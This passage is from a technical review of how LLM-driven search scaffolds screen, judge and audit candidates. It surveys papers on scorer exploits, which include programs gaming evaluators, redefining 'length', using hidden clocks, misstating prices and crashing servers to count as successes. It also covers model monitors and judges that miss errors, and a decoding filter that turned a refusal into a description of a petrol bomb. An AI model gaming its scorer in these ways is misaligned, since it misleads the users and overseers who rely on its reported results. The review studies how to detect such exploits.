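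In the paper's table, the stronger model's screened runs tie with the unscreened ones when there is no history database and do worse when there is one, although the paper's text says that screening helped this model. The screen protects a user who would otherwise accept a score of 10^10, but so does the rule against scores above 3, which uses no tokens. No exploit in the unscreened runs scored between 2.636 and 3, so the rule removed every exploit that could have won. An auditor could have put the same limit into the scorer before the search.

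The rule applied only after the search, so exploits could become parents in the unscreened runs. Vesper divides its programs into five groups of at most five and picks a parent from the top 20% of a group 70% of the time. In a full group, the top 20% is one program, so a single exploit could be the parent of most new programs in its group. The unscreened searches still reached 2.63599. But three of the stronger model's four conditions ended on exactly that score, and the weaker model came within 0.00001 of it, so the task may leave little room for improvement. Exploits chosen as parents might do more damage on a harder task.

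The checker flagged none of the weaker model's programs, and that model's unscreened runs produced no impossible scores either. With screening, its best score fell from 2.636 to 2.627. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the drop to the tokens spent on checking, which left fewer for new programs. Since the screen rejected nothing, it could have lowered the score only in this way. But screening reduced the number of programs by only nine. In the runs with the database, it reduced the number by only three, yet the score fell even further, to 2.612. Three missing programs can hardly explain that drop, so chance differences between runs are a more likely cause.

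The screen's overhead is clearer than its effect on scores. Without the database, the screen added about 30,000 tokens per program, and the stronger model produced a quarter fewer programs. If all the extra tokens went to the cheap checker, though, it accounted for only about $10 of the roughly $300 that a screened run cost. A scaffold could reduce this overhead by checking only programs whose scores would qualify them as parents.

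The checker's accuracy is unknown because the paper does not compare its verdicts with reliable labels. Unlike a formal certificate, a verdict can be wrong, either by flagging a legitimate program or by missing an exploit. The share of flagged programs doubled when agents could read the history, but the increase might reflect more exploits or more false alarms.

The same strong model also ran in OpenEvolve, which requests each program in a single call and gives the model no access to files. It wrote about 1,500 programs per run, and none received an impossible score. Vesper's agents, by contrast, work in a directory that contains the evaluation code. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, but these results suggest that denying agents access to the scorer would prevent some of the exploits that the screen has to catch.

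### Screening to save hardware time

When scoring is slow, a screen can save resources even if it is not very accurate. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one in an evolutionary search for faster GPU kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. Compiling a kernel for a test takes at least a minute, and the number of available GPUs limits how many tests can run at once, whereas language models can check many kernels in parallel.

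In each round, several models propose a total of eight kernels. Three model verifiers read each one. The first judges whether it will compile, the second whether it uses memory correctly, and the third whether its numerical results will be right. Each gives a yes or no, and the four kernels with the most yeses go to the GPUs.

Writing good prompts for the verifiers by hand proved difficult, so the researchers had another model revise them repeatedly, using summaries of the verifiers' mistakes. They tuned each verifier on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The verifiers were 82% accurate for compilation, 80% for memory and 73% for numerical results. With only 30 kernels, each figure could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, though the verifiers did about as well on some 20 new kernels.

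The screen raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for the forward pass, the calculation that produces a neural network's output. It was especially good at removing kernels that would not compile. Part of the gain may have come from better prompts, because the scaffold shows the models up to five earlier kernels that worked.

At the unscreened rate, testing all eight proposals would yield 4.4 to 5.6 valid kernels. Testing only the four that the verifiers prefer yields 3.2 to 3.4. The screen halves the number of hardware tests but loses about a third of the valid kernels, and one of those lost might have been the fastest. Passing a faulty kernel matters much less, because the GPU test that follows will usually expose it.

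The screen does not help when the GPU test is flawed. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark that *KernelBench-Verified* later repaired, the search achieved an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 once Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with known flaws. In some of these tasks, the correct outputs are so small that rounding errors can dominate them, and a kernel that skips part of the work may still pass. Some exploits appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the reference. The remedy was to audit the objective by creating a new benchmark with more varied inputs and starting conditions.

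### A limit on each candidate or on the average

A screen usually compares each candidate's risk with a fixed threshold. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, propose choosing at random among the candidates and limiting only the expected risk of that choice. Let π_i be the probability of returning response i. M_i is how much more helpful the response is than a standard refusal, and Δ_i is how much riskier it is. For each prompt, a solver finds the probabilities that

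maximise Σ π_i M_i, subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T

where T is the risk budget.

In a hypothetical example, response A has a helpfulness of 1 and a risk of 2%, and response B has a helpfulness of 3 and a risk of 15%. With a 10% risk threshold for each response, the scaffold always returns A. With a 10% limit on expected risk, it can return B eight times in 13 and A the other five, because A's low risk offsets B's. Average helpfulness rises from 1 to 2.23. The two rules differ only when the most helpful candidate's risk exceeds the limit; otherwise, both return that candidate.

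Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the two rules on 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 existing responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Both rules used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The best of seven thresholds, 0.1, led to a safe response on 338 prompts, and the limit on expected risk led to one on 419. On 81 prompts, the threshold failed after rejecting a safe response in the pool. In 55 of these cases, the rejected response had a risk score between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers argue that averaging lets such borderline responses back in.

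The size of this advantage is uncertain because a table in the paper's appendix lists 392 safe responses for the best threshold instead of 338. The higher count would shrink the lead from 81 prompts to 27, but the counts for neighbouring thresholds (313 at 0.2 and 292 at 0.3) fit 338 better.

The threshold might also have done better at a stricter setting. The number of safe responses was still rising as the threshold fell to 0.1, the lowest value tested. Taking the response with the lowest risk score gave a safe one on 436 prompts, more than either rule did. The limit on expected risk gave only 262 with a looser budget of T = 0. The strictness of the setting may therefore explain more of the result than the averaging does. The method's clearer advantage over picking the lowest risk is that its responses were slightly more informative, averaging 2.11 compared with 1.99 on a scale from 1 to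 3.

A user who draws responses at random, as the method prescribes, would also get more unsafe ones than the 21 left by the count of 419 safe responses to 440 prompts. The expected unsafe rate was 15.5%, or 68 prompts. The count presumably refers to the most likely response for each prompt.

As in the earlier calculation with 16 candidates, ranking undid part of the benefit of screening. Llama Guard missed 42% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, so about 18% of the responses that passed were unsafe. But when the scaffold picked the most helpful response that passed at the default threshold of 0.5, the pick was unsafe on 156 prompts, or 35%. For a dangerous request, a response that complies often looks more helpful than one that refuses.

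Limiting average risk has a drawback when a single candidate could do serious damage. In the invented example, suppose a third response were certain to cause harm but had a very high helpfulness score. The scaffold could return it 8% of the time and A otherwise and still keep the expected risk at 10%, whereas a threshold would always exclude it.

Both rules also depend on good risk scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every score is off by at most ε, a budget of T − 2ε keeps the true expected risk below T. One ε covers the error in the response's score and the other covers the error in the refusal's score. But the guarantee requires a limit on the error in every candidate's score, which is much harder to establish than a low average error. When a model with 1 billion parameters scored the candidates itself, the method's expected unsafe rate was 41.5%, compared with 22% to 31% for six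 other selection rules.

The two rules gave similar results on 100 everyday requests, half of them on sensitive subjects such as medication or tax. Nearly all the risk scores were between 0.001 and 0.04. Responses chosen by either rule, or by helpfulness alone, beat a reference response 93% to 98% of the time. The limit on expected risk led to three refusals, and the other rules led to none.

### Screening text as the model writes it

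A screen can also act before a candidate is complete. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) check a response after every token. Their method accepts a proposed token if the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, including that token, is at least a threshold c. Otherwise the model proposes up to 39 more tokens, and the method takes the first that passes, without ranking them.

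If V were known exactly, the method could limit how often it interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. With p as the probability of a safe response before the model starts writing,

chance of interrupting a safe response ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, which start at (1 − p)/p. Among responses that end safely, the expected value of these odds never rises from one token to the next. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The method interrupts a response when the odds exceed (1 − c)/c, so the chance of a false alarm is at most the starting odds divided by this threshold. For a prompt with p = 0.9, this bound is about 11% with c = 0.5 and 3% with c = 0.2.

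In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on sampled responses that another model had labelled safe or unsafe. Since the bound doesn't hold for an estimate, they set c by experiment. They recorded the lowest estimate in each of several hundred safe responses, then chose c so that at most a share α of these responses would have triggered the filter. This controls false alarms even with a poor estimator, as long as new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It doesn't control misses, because a poor estimator requires a lower c, which lets more unsafe text through.

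On HH-RLHF, a collection of prompts that includes many harmful requests, a judge model rated 84% of the unfiltered responses safe.

| Limit on false alarms (α) | Safe | Helpful | Unchanged by the filter | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68% |

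The strictest limit on false alarms did not improve safety. Raising the share of safe responses to 93.5% required letting the filter alter up to 45% of the responses that were already safe. That limit is very high, but each false alarm does less damage than it would in a screen for finished candidates. The model replaces a token and continues, so the user still gets a response. Moving from the 5% limit to the 45% limit lowered the share of helpful responses by five percentage points and slowed the model's writing by about 10%.

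The filter can't lower a prompt's chance of a safe response when it uses exact values. Estimated values don't guarantee this, and a filter that helps on average can still make a particular response worse. In one example, a user asked how to make a petrol bomb. The unfiltered model declined and suggested legal projects instead. The filter changed the wording in the middle of the refusal, and the response then described how the device is made.

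### When nothing passes

If no candidate passes, the scaffold can refuse, draw new candidates or use the least bad one. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method refuses when no choice of probabilities meets the risk budget. A refusal is a usable reply in a conversation, but in software repair it leaves the bug in place. Poor risk scores can also make refusals common. On a set of factual questions where the models scored their own answers, the method refused 38% of the time with the 1-billion-parameter model and 17% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

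Drawing again works when tokens fail by chance, but works badly when the failures have a common cause. If one token in ten passes, the chance that all 40 fail is 1.5%. But at the loosest limit on false alarms, where the threshold c is highest, Einbinder and colleagues found a fallback rate of 70% with 10 draws per token and 71.5% with 80, probably because the text already written affects the estimate more than the next token does. Returning to an earlier sentence and continuing differently might work better than drawing more tokens. More draws also make an imperfect check more likely to pass something bad, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with code.

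If all 40 tokens fail, value-filtered decoding picks the one with the highest estimate and continues, though the text may then be below the safety threshold. This did little visible harm in these experiments. Even at the setting where the fallback rate was 68%, 96% of responses were safe, and the threshold was so strict that many of the rejected tokens were probably harmless.

The kernel search always sends the best four of its eight proposals to the GPUs, even when all eight are faulty. In that case, the scaffold wastes four tests and can try again. Always choosing the least bad candidates is dangerous when no further check follows. If all 16 patches in the date-reading example had memorised the tests, a scaffold with this rule would deliver one of them, whereas the developer would learn from a refusal that the search had failed.

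An evolutionary search can also recover from a rejection by returning to earlier parents. When Vesper's checker rejects a program, the scaffold picks a parent from those it already has, so the only loss is the tokens spent on the rejected program. In an average run of the stronger model without the history database, the checker flagged 26 programs, which used about 3 million of the 40 million tokens.

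## Experiments that compare checking during the search with checking afterwards

### One docking problem, checked at different stages

In an evolutionary search, a check also affects which candidates become parents. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a spacecraft-docking problem by applying the same check at different stages. The spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target. A controller, the rule that converts position and speed into thrust, has to bring it within 2 centimetres and nearly to rest, while obeying a speed limit that tightens near the target.

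A simulation can show only that a controller works from the starting points someone tried, whereas a certificate covers every starting point in a region. The certificate is a piece of mathematics attached to the design, and a program can check it without trusting whoever proposed it. Here it is a function V that assigns a number to each combination of position and speed. Like height in a bowl, V is zero at the target and higher further away. The checker confirms that every control step lowers V by at least a fixed proportion, that every state with V below a certain threshold is within the speed limit, and that all the mission's starting states are below that threshold. Together, these conditions ensure that the spacecraft stays within the speed limit.

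The certificate also gives a guaranteed docking time. If each step multiplies V by at most ρ, then

V after n steps ≤ ρ^n × V at the start

The guarantee is the smallest n at which the right-hand side is low enough to put the spacecraft within the tolerance. In a typical run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposing the designs, ρ was 0.772, so after 38 one-second steps V was at most about 0.005% of its starting value, which was low enough to meet the tolerance.

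In the comparison of placements, new designs came from random changes to the numbers in the controller and its certificate, not from a language model. Each of 20 runs started with 28 designs and added 506, keeping the best ones as parents.

| How the search chose its elite | New designs certified, out of 10,120 | Guaranteed docking time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost alone | 0 | none |
| Simulated cost alone, with new certificates sought afterwards | 2 | 88 and 223 steps |
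| Simulated cost, with half the places reserved for certified designs | 515 | 344 steps (median) |
| The guaranteed time itself | – | 152 steps (median) |

When the search ranked designs by simulated cost alone, it soon dropped all 144 certified designs in the starting populations and produced no new ones. Still, 9,399 of the new designs passed a quick numerical test of stability. A simulation runs only the controller, so ranking by simulated cost does not select for a valid certificate, and a good controller could have ended up with a useless one.

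Jain and colleagues tested this explanation by seeking new certificates for all 9,399 controllers. One standard method certified none of them, and a more thorough one certified two in 3.7 hours of computing. Both methods had succeeded on controllers from the starting populations, so the search had probably moved to controllers that are hard to certify in this way. Many of the other 9,397 may still be safe, but an engineer who needs a proof can't use them.

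Reserving half the places for certified designs produced new certified designs in every run. This is a mild form of candidate screen, because uncertified designs can still fill the other half. In a fixed pool, screening first and checking down the list afterwards return the same winner. Here the screen changed the pool, which without it contained almost no certified designs for a final check to select. However, fewer new designs passed the stability test with the screen (7,002) than without it (9,399).

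Ranking designs by their guaranteed time changes the search's objective. It cut the median docking time from 344 steps to 152, but part of that gain is to be expected, because only this search was optimized to shorten the guaranteed time. The search also ranked every certified design above every uncertified one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the stricter screen.

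Improving the guarantee can worsen simulated performance. In separate runs where a language model directed the search, every final design had a certificate. Designs optimised for simulated cost had costs of 0.73 to 1.99 and guaranteed times of 205 to 7,224 steps. Most designs optimised for a stand-in for the guarantee had guaranteed times of 56 to 80 steps, but costs ranged from 1.99 to 3.57. An engineer still has to decide whether the guarantee or simulated performance matters more.

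Random mutation was also a weak search method. Established control-design methods guaranteed docking in 40 to 52 steps. A stronger proposer might lose fewer certificates when its candidates are ranked by simulated cost.

### Why a model judge may behave differently

The certificate check uses exact fractions, takes milliseconds and never passes a design that lacks the stated property. It can reject a safe controller, but only designs with the guarantee get the places reserved for certified designs. A model judge can miss exploits, so a search that reserves places for designs the judge approves will also breed from those it wrongly approved.

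Suppose one parent in 100 carries an exploit the judge can't recognise, and such parents score well enough to leave twice as many surviving descendants per round as sound ones. The odds that a parent carries the exploit start at 1 to 99 and double each round. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, so 56% of the parents carry it. An auditor who tested the judge on the starting pool would have found a very low miss rate. The docking experiment therefore supports checking early when the check is sound, but we can't use it to predict how much a fallible judge would help.

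Even a sound check depends on the model of the world behind the proof, so an auditor of the objective has to examine that model too. In a second problem, a spacecraft has to stay close to a target that can manoeuvre, and the search minimises the guaranteed maximum distance between them. The certificates used a simplified calculation that ignores how thrust shifts the spacecraft's position within each one-second step. Jain and colleagues later rechecked 12 of the best designs with a more accurate calculation. All 12 still had a valid guarantee, but the guaranteed distance grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs that had looked best, and by only 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. The original top six lost their lead, apparently because selection had favoured designs that benefited from the simplification.

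### An audit of 600 finished searches

A check after the search can still correct the result if the search has produced a sound candidate. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 600 evolutionary runs at IBM Research. The runs covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. As a baseline, the researchers had the same model write 8,000 independent programs per task and compared the best results at equal token counts.

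One task was to schedule 300 transactions. The best program from the AdaEvolve method scored 5.06 times the baseline by placing only three of them, and the scorer accepted it. Oved and colleagues then credited each run only with its best program that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's result fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times the baseline, and the OpenEvolve method's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. The EvoX method's result stayed at 1.04 because its winning programs had all placed every transaction.

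The audit required few checks. The researchers went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its recorded score would beat the best sound program so far. This took about six re-runs per search, compared with 200 for checking everything. A simple calculation shows why the number can be so low. If scores arrived in random order, the k-th program would have a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so 200 programs would produce

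1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9

new leaders on average, and 10,000 programs would produce only 9.8. The close match with the audit is partly luck, because scores in an evolutionary search tend to rise, and every exploit that outscores the best sound program adds a check. Still, checking only new leaders can take far less work than checking every program, as Vesper's screen did at about 30,000 tokens each.

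This audit follows the order of the search, so a scaffold could run the same check during the search and prevent each exploit that gets the highest score so far from becoming a parent. The IBM runs had no such protection. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. A reviewer working down the final ranking would have had to reject 69 programs before reaching one that didn't use that exploit.

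Three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs had no sound program near the top. Oved and colleagues dropped these runs from the comparison, which makes evolutionary search look slightly better than it was, since a user would have paid for them too. They did not repeat the searches with the check in place, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better those runs would have gone.

Re-running programs did not catch every exploit. In a second task, programs had to plan a data broadcast across cloud servers at the lowest transfer cost. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted. A plan with false prices therefore looked equally cheap on every re-run, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it. Two of the 113 winners that the researchers could re-run misstated their price, and removing one of them lowered EvoX's result from 1.08 times the baseline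 to 1.05.

In 22 of 120 runs on a third task, which schedules requests to a language model, the highest-scoring program failed a check on how many requests it had served. The scorer accepted programs that served as few as 2% of requests. The logs already recorded this share, so the researchers could exclude these programs without running anything. They recommend storing a similar number for every candidate. On two geometry tasks, where the scorer checks that the output is valid, the audit found no exploits.

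The audit is also relevant to whether a user needs evolutionary search. With exploits removed and tokens equal, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. When the results are that close, independent sampling has an advantage for oversight, because an exploit in the pool has no descendants. But evolutionary search led by 23% to 28% in the other three combinations, all on one of the geometry tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks. That model's winners contained no transaction-scheduling exploit, so auditing one model's runs may not show what another will exploit.

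### When the reviewer reads the same number

Re-running the broadcast plans repeated the scorer's mistake because both relied on the same false prices. A final review has the same weakness if it relies only on the score that selected the winner. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an AI agent that revised the fire component of a global vegetation model. The scorer averaged the model's accuracy over the world's regions. The original model predicted too much burning in regions with few fires, so the agent tried formulas that reduced burning. The same reduction can make predictions worse in boreal forests, where fires do occur.

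The agent produced an aggressive version of one formula and a gentler one. The aggressive version scored 0.6774 globally, compared with 0.6767 for the gentler one. But the aggressive version lowered accuracy in the boreal regions by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one.

An average can easily hide such damage. In an invented example with 20 equally weighted regions, a fall of 0.086 in one region lowers the average by 0.0043, but a gain of only 0.005 in each of the other 19 raises it by slightly more. A reviewer who checks only whether the winner has the highest average will always confirm the choice and miss the damage.

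Srinivasan and Paragiri replace this question with a candidate-effect audit. For each serious candidate, the audit records which regions improve, get worse or stay the same, and how each component of the score changes. It also looks for a permitted input, such as dryness or rainfall, that separates the regions that gained from those that lost, and includes a limited test of whether that input explains the difference. The reviewer then classifies the candidate, for example as sound on both the average and the details, as a trade-off that improves one region but makes another worse, or as the candidate that wins on score but fails the regional test.

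A separate program monitored the agent and sent this evidence to a judge model whenever the agent reached a decision. In the fire case, the judge rejected the aggressive formula, and the run ended with the gentler one. The monitor could also reopen a search that the agent had declared finished. In another run it did so and prompted the agent for combinations it had not tried, but the run still ended with the original model.

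The evidence for the whole procedure is thin. The fire case is a single run, and the difference of 0.0007 in global score is within the noise, so the average mostly failed to distinguish the candidates rather than favouring the wrong one. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the judge should not be the agent that produced the candidates. An agent working without the monitor did worsen results in the boreal regions, even though its instructions required regional checks. But GPT-5.5 served as both agent and judge, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the judge's independence from the effect of organised regional evidence.

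An auditor could also build the regional evidence into the scorer, for example by setting a minimum accuracy for each region. The search would then stop favouring candidates that the reviewer would reject. The reviewer would still need some evidence that the scorer did not use.

### Correct plans that lost the vote

A reviewer who rejects the winning candidate still has to find a better one. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct candidate was in the pool but lost. The task was to plan disaster-response work by connecting up to 26 kinds of tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. For each of 183 test problems, the scaffold generated a set of plans, removed those that broke the tools' interface rules, scored each remaining plan by how many times it appeared, and returned the one with the highest score.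 The researchers used two models and several ways of generating plans, for a total of 11 pools per problem.

In each set of pools, the scaffold had a correct plan but returned a wrong one on 18 to 34 of the 183 problems. The interface screen caused none of these losses, because it rejected no correct plans among the 45,246 candidates. But it rarely helped. It changed the selected plan in only 16 of 2,013 cases, and six of those changes corrected a wrong plan. A plan can connect the tools in a permitted way and still send the wrong image to one of them, which the screen did not test for.

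The losses came from the vote. On one problem, 25 of 32 plans made the same mistake of running steps in sequence that should have been independent. When Chen and colleagues examined 60 lost votes, 57 of the winning plans contained real errors in the choice of tools or the flow of information. The other three differed from the reference only in the order of some steps, which did no harm.

With one method and the model GPT-4o-mini, the number of problems answered correctly reached 131 with eight plans per problem and then stopped rising. With 32 plans per problem, the pools contained correct answers to 153 problems, but the scaffold still returned correct answers to only 131.

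The correct plan often came second or third, so a reviewer who compared the leading plans might have recovered many of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues gave a model the tool specifications and the top three plans. In 181 cases from the nine main sets of pools, the vote was wrong but a correct plan was in the top three. The model chose a correct plan in 90 of these cases, compared with an expected 66 for a random choice. But it also replaced the vote's correct choice with a wrong one in 175 other cases, a net loss of 85, or about nine per set.

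The vote had been right in 1,141 cases, far more than it had got wrong. The reviewer corrected 90 wrong decisions but overturned 15.3% of the right ones, well above the 7.9% at which its corrections and new errors would have balanced. Its wrong replacements often added steps, so it may have rated longer plans as better.

Letting the model intervene only when the vote was close removed most of the harm but brought no reliable gain. Even the best threshold, chosen after the results were known, fixed only four more cases than it spoiled. With a simpler judge using GPT-4o, now an old model, results ranged from 6 more correct answers per set to 22 fewer. A newer judge might do better, and so might one that can run the plans, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

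The IBM audit could safely move down its ranking because re-running a schedule shows whether it places all 300 transactions. A judge's preference for another plan is a much weaker reason to replace the winner. If the judge's objections are often false alarms, the scaffold can send the winning plan to a person or a different check for closer review, without automatically promoting the runner-up.

### Judging a solution before it is finished

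Some checks, such as a filter on each word a model writes or a check before a web agent's next click, have to act on a partial candidate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of monitoring with a review of the finished text. It used 237 numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions, written by three language models. Of these, 107 contained an error, which physicists and other models helped to locate. Eight monitor models judged each solution both in full and one step at a time without seeing the later steps.

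| Average over eight monitors | Complete solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions where the monitor named the first false step | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed solutions where it missed the error | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The 2.3-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the figure for complete solutions, which has a 95% interval of 60.5% to 66.6%. The fall in exact location is clearer. A later step can reveal an earlier mistake, for example by producing an impossible result, but a monitor working step by step has to decide without that clue.

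Repeated decisions also add up to more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it flags a sound 12-step solution with probability

1 − 0.98^12 = 21.5%

In the experiment, the monitor with the most false alarms flagged about 82% of sound solutions when it worked step by step, while the most selective one flagged about 3%. So false alarms can be a much smaller problem with a stronger monitor.

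Yeadon and colleagues warn that the two conditions differ in cost and information, so the gap does not measure the effect of early checking alone. The step-by-step condition hid the later text, divided the solution into parts and required a decision on each part. The correct location of an error was also sometimes uncertain. When both teams of annotators marked an error, they chose the same step only 51.4% of the time. The errors were ordinary mistakes in physics, and deliberate exploits may be easier or harder to spot early.

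The results suggest using early checks for problems that are already visible, such as a click that would place an order or a program that won't compile. When an early objection depends on how an argument will turn out, the scaffold could save it for a review of the finished candidate, if continuing until then does no harm. The comparison gives no reason to delay the screen in an evolutionary search like Vesper's, because that screen already checks complete programs.

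A finished solution's conclusion can also mislead the monitor. In another part of the study, Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the solution's own wrong answer and told them it was correct. The monitors flagged these flawed solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they received the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they received no answer. The true answer helped them catch solutions that ended wrongly, but it did not clearly help with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which resemble a scorer exploit in that the result looks fine.

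A winning candidate's high score could influence a final reviewer in the same way, although the study did not test scores. As a precaution, the reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the score. When monitors judged a solution first and learned the true answer afterwards, they located the first error in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start. But learning the answer led some monitors to withdraw valid objections to solutions that had a correct answer but faulty reasoning, so the scaffold should keep a record of the first verdict.

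## What users of search scaffolds report

The experiments so far compared placements under conditions that researchers chose. People who use search scaffolds for their own work encounter unplanned failures, and some have described what went wrong and how they noticed. Their accounts can't establish how often exploits occur, because users can't report exploits they didn't notice. The accounts also rarely establish causes, since users tend to fix several things before the next run.

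### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves, without strict limits on computing. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and collected their messages and the settings of every experiment.

The critique agent checked each set-up before launch against a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen during development. It was good at finding these common exploits, but new ones still emerged often during the runs. One program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it, presumably because the scorer measured a list's length. A list of known exploits is unlikely to include a trick like that. Bäuerle and colleagues did not count the exploits or use a comparison group, so their study doesn't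 show what share the critique agent prevented. They built the interface, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence that such tools are effective.

To find exploits, participants looked at what the program had constructed, such as a set of points or a matrix, and at pictures of it. They also watched the score over time, because if it rose only in tiny steps, chance or rounding error might explain the whole improvement. They rarely found exploits by reading code, since a program could be more than 1,000 lines long.

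Part of the work was to make the scorer informative without making it misleading. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions could not guide the search, because it did not separate better incomplete solutions from worse ones. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for every missed edge, so that incomplete solutions could guide the search without outscoring complete ones.

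Users can also damage the scorer by accident. AlphaEvolve cannot change it during a run, but an AI assistant helps users write and revise it beforehand. One participant complained that asking this assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Participants also found it hard to tell their many slightly different experiments apart. An audit covers only one version of the scorer, so a user who revises the code has to repeat the audit and record which version each run used.

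Bérczi's paper, one of several from this study, describes about eleven runs on a single problem. Geometers remove a singular point, such as the place where a curve crosses itself, by repeatedly applying a transformation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a quantity they can calculate from the current shape and which keeps falling. AlphaEvolve searched for such a function. The scorer simulated a simplified version of the process on a fixed list of singularities and counted a violation whenever five steps passed without the function reaching a new lowest value.

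In the first few runs, some programs used information that works as a clock, such as the number of components that earlier blow-ups had added to the shape. With a clock, a function can count down by one at every step, so its value always falls, whatever the shape. Bérczi restricted the inputs and had the scorer call each function twice on the same input, rejecting it if the outputs differed. This test catches hidden memory and randomness, but a function that used a clock among the permitted inputs would still pass.

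Bérczi's final ranking functions use the number and total multiplicity of the added components. He considers this legitimate because established algorithms also rely on these components as a record of earlier steps. The same kind of input was a cheat in another program, and a mathematician had to distinguish the two uses.

Bérczi plotted the ranking values for a reference case and logged the violations at each stage. From these records, he found that some perfect scores came from weak tests or a faulty scorer. Later, a 24-hour AlphaEvolve run produced a function with no violations on any of the 71 test cases, but GPT-5.2 Pro, a separate model, found a singularity outside the list on which the function failed. Bérczi added this counterexample and other difficult cases to bring the list to 100, and after about four more hours AlphaEvolve found a function that passed them all. He offers it as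 a conjecture, because passing 100 tests does not prove that it always works.

He spent more time revising the tests, inputs and penalties than on any other part of the project. Language models had written much of the scorer's code, so he also had to check it repeatedly for errors. That is a lot of time for an objective audit, but he spent much of it working out what the mathematical goal should be.

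### Short runs before long ones

A Google DeepMind team adopted this cycle of running and repairing as its standard procedure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the team's search for better probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One long AlphaEvolve run evaluated about 2,500 designs.

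The team recommends starting with a short run and checking its results on measures that the search did not optimise. If the results on those measures lag behind the score, engineers find out why, fix the scorer and start a larger run. The short run is in effect an audit of the objective, with the search itself producing the test candidates. It will miss flaws that appear only after long optimisation, so the team repeats the check as the runs grow.

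One common problem was noise. Training the same design from a different random starting point gives a slightly different probe, and some starting points lead to higher scores by chance. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in their long run came from such luck. They reduced the noise by training each design from several starting points.

That repair uses computing that could have gone to more candidates. Averaging four training runs halves the typical error but quadruples the work of scoring. In the earlier example, where true value and error had equal variance, halving the error made the best of 16 candidates as good as the best of about 48 scored once each. Reaching that level takes 64 training runs with averaging and about 48 without it. Averaging is still useful if writing a new candidate takes a lot of computing, or if candidates with lucky scores would become parents.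 It also gives the user a more accurate estimate of how good the winner is.

The final probe closed about half of the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe, by the error measure that guided the search. On the paper's main test, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a reduction of 28%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the main test weights the types of error differently and the team retrained the probes on more varied data. Still, Kramár and colleagues report smaller gains on the main test than the search had led them to expect.

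They also encountered an exploit in a separate search for difficult test prompts. The scorer counted a missing response as a success, and the search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem. The flaw was in a single scoring rule, which an auditor could have tested with an empty response before the search began.

The final programs were also harder to review than early ones. The best late programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked the model for crazy suggestions. An early, much simpler design achieved about two thirds of the total improvement, with an error of 2.87% on the main test. A reviewer who can see earlier candidates might reasonably prefer a simple program like this to a slightly better one that nobody fully understands.

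### A missing length check and an unenforced lock

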